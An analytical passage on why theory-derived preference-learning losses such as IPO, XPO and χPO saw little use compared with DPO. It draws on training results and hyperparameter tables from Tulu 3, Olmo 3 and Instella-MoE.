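The guarantees for XPO and χPO assume an exactly minimised loss, a model that can represent the optimal policy, and Bradley–Terry preferences. Real training satisfies none of these exactly. Theorists are working on the second assumption. For instance, *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) cites *Why DPO is a misspecified estimator and how to fix it* (2026), where "misspecified" means that the model cannot represent the right answer.

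Broken assumptions are not enough to make an algorithm fail, since DPO has improved models even when its own assumptions did not hold. Its equivalence to RLHF also depends on the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited data and a fully minimised loss. DPO improved the reasoning version of *Olmo 3*, although the training met none of these conditions. Each pair contained answers from two other models, and the larger model's answer was always preferred, which no finite difference in reward can reproduce. Training also made only one pass over the pairs. *Tulu 3* used a version of DPO that divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. This breaks the link to the RLHF objective, but the version did best in the paper's tests.

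DPO spread because it takes much less machine time than PPO, a benefit that doesn't depend on its theorem. In a comparison for *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a fourteenfold difference in machine time, and PPO scored slightly lower. The developers did not tune PPO much and say it might have done better than DPO with more effort, but they judged DPO more efficient. Lambert thinks the most important effect of DPO and its relatives is that they made experiments more accessible. Anyone who runs DPO saves this time, whatever form real preferences take, whereas IPO helps only when DPO would have overfitted, and XPO only when good responses are rare.

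Some assumptions do matter in practice. χPO's proof assumes that the reference policy wrote the responses, and χPO scored far below DPO when Rashidinejad and Tian used it to train on other models' responses. Olmo 3's preference pairs also violate this assumption, so its developers had a good reason not to choose χPO, whether or not they considered it.

Other failures have causes that analyzing the loss would not reveal. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. According to *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, DPO at first made the model less accurate. Its developers noticed that the mechanisms for spreading work evenly across the sub-networks had settings meant for much higher learning rates. After they switched those mechanisms off, DPO improved the model's helpfulness and preserved its reasoning.

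### Early stopping and other cheap substitutes

DPO itself caught on only after several months. Lambert recalls that people first had to find the right data and settings, in particular "surprisingly low learning rates". Those settings also give much of the protection that theorists later built into new losses. *Tulu 3* tested length-normalised DPO with six combinations of settings on the same data.

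| Passes over the data | Learning rate | β | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | – | 55.7 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 46.8 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 53.4 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 55.2 |
| 3 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 55.7 |
| 3 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 56.1 |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 57.3 |

(With length normalisation, a β of 5 corresponds to 0.025 in ordinary DPO for a response of 200 tokens.)

With a β of 5, three passes over the data left the model worse than it was before preference training. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth of its value recovered 2.7 points, and making one pass instead of three recovered 3.9. Changing the settings moved the score by up to 10.5 points, more than any change of data or loss in the earlier table, although each row appears to be a single run.

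IPO's central argument, that β can lose its influence over the best DPO policy, had little bearing on the results in the table. Raising β from 2 to 15 improved the score by 8.9 points, so even after three passes, training was probably still far from the minimum that the proof describes.

Early stopping is a crude tool because the best stopping point differs between tasks. In *Olmo 3*, scores on AlpacaEval and logic puzzles stopped improving at about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while scores on competition mathematics were still rising. The developers had to find one compromise for all tasks by trying several dataset sizes and learning rates. IPO wouldn't have resolved this conflict either, because it sets the same target gap for every pair, whatever the task.

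Instead of exploring with XPO, developers can choose pairs from a varied set of responses. For each prompt, *Tulu 3* sampled four responses from a pool of models, had GPT-4o rate them, and paired the best with a lower-rated one. A stronger model in the pool may readily give a good answer that the model being trained almost never finds. This works only for developers who have a stronger model to learn from. A company whose model is already the best has to find new answers some other way, so exploration should be most useful to the few companies at the frontier.

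If easier substitutes are the reason, theory-derived losses should beat DPO when the settings are bad and tie with it when they are good. The χPO paper's summarization experiment fits this pattern, with χPO far ahead at a very small β and tied with DPO at the usual settings. The comparison by Gorbatovski and colleagues fits too. They conclude that after tuning, every method they tested performs about as well as DPO or worse. For IPO and χPO, this explanation has the most direct support.

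### Is secrecy hiding their use?

Secrecy can't explain the choices of open developers, since *Tulu 3* and *Olmo 3* describe failed experiments as well as final recipes. When the Tülu 3 team revisited its choice of algorithm in 2024, it tested SimPO, PPO and two forms of DPO, but not IPO, XPO or χPO.

Closed companies may be different, and outsiders have little evidence either way. Lambert and Timbers say that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF. A company with such a system would have little use for an offline loss like IPO's, but it could add a chi-squared penalty or an exploration bonus to its reinforcement learning without anyone outside knowing.

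### What practitioners and theorists say

Lambert describes the change as a shift in attention. In his 2026 lecture, he recalls that working on DPO methods in 2024 felt as exciting as reinforcement learning did in 2025 or tool use in 2026. He adds that many papers kept making minor changes to the algorithm. *Research in the Wild* (Geng and Lambert, 2026) lists IPO, SimPO, REBEL and others under the heading "Algorithm Zoo", dated 2023 to 2024. It then turns to what matters in paired data, the question that led to Olmo 3's weak losers.

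DPO's popularity also reinforced itself. Ivison and colleagues say they studied only DPO because it was the most popular variant and earlier comparisons had found the others similar. This choice was reasonable for each group of researchers, but it meant that DPO kept getting better data and settings while its rivals did not. Lambert predicted in an earlier edition of his textbook that the success of reasoning models would bring investment back to reinforcement learning for preferences too. That would strengthen reinforcement learning's lead over DPO and leave less room for improved versions of DPO's loss.

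Theorists often judge their work by a different standard. Munos and colleagues wrote that they had not set out to show that Nash-MD was superior, and Song and colleagues presented their coverage theorem as an explanation of earlier experiments. Such statements imply that an algorithm can be valuable for what its analysis explains, even if nobody trains a model with it. The analysis behind IPO, for example, traces DPO's overfitting to its logistic loss.

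*Olmo 3* offers some support for this reply. It reports that too much preference training hurt the model, and it cites the IPO paper among theoretical results showing that early stopping is important. Its developers accepted the IPO paper's warning about overfitting but kept DPO's loss. The citation doesn't show that theory guided them, since they describe their measurements as consistent with the theory, and the falling scores would have been reason enough to stop early.
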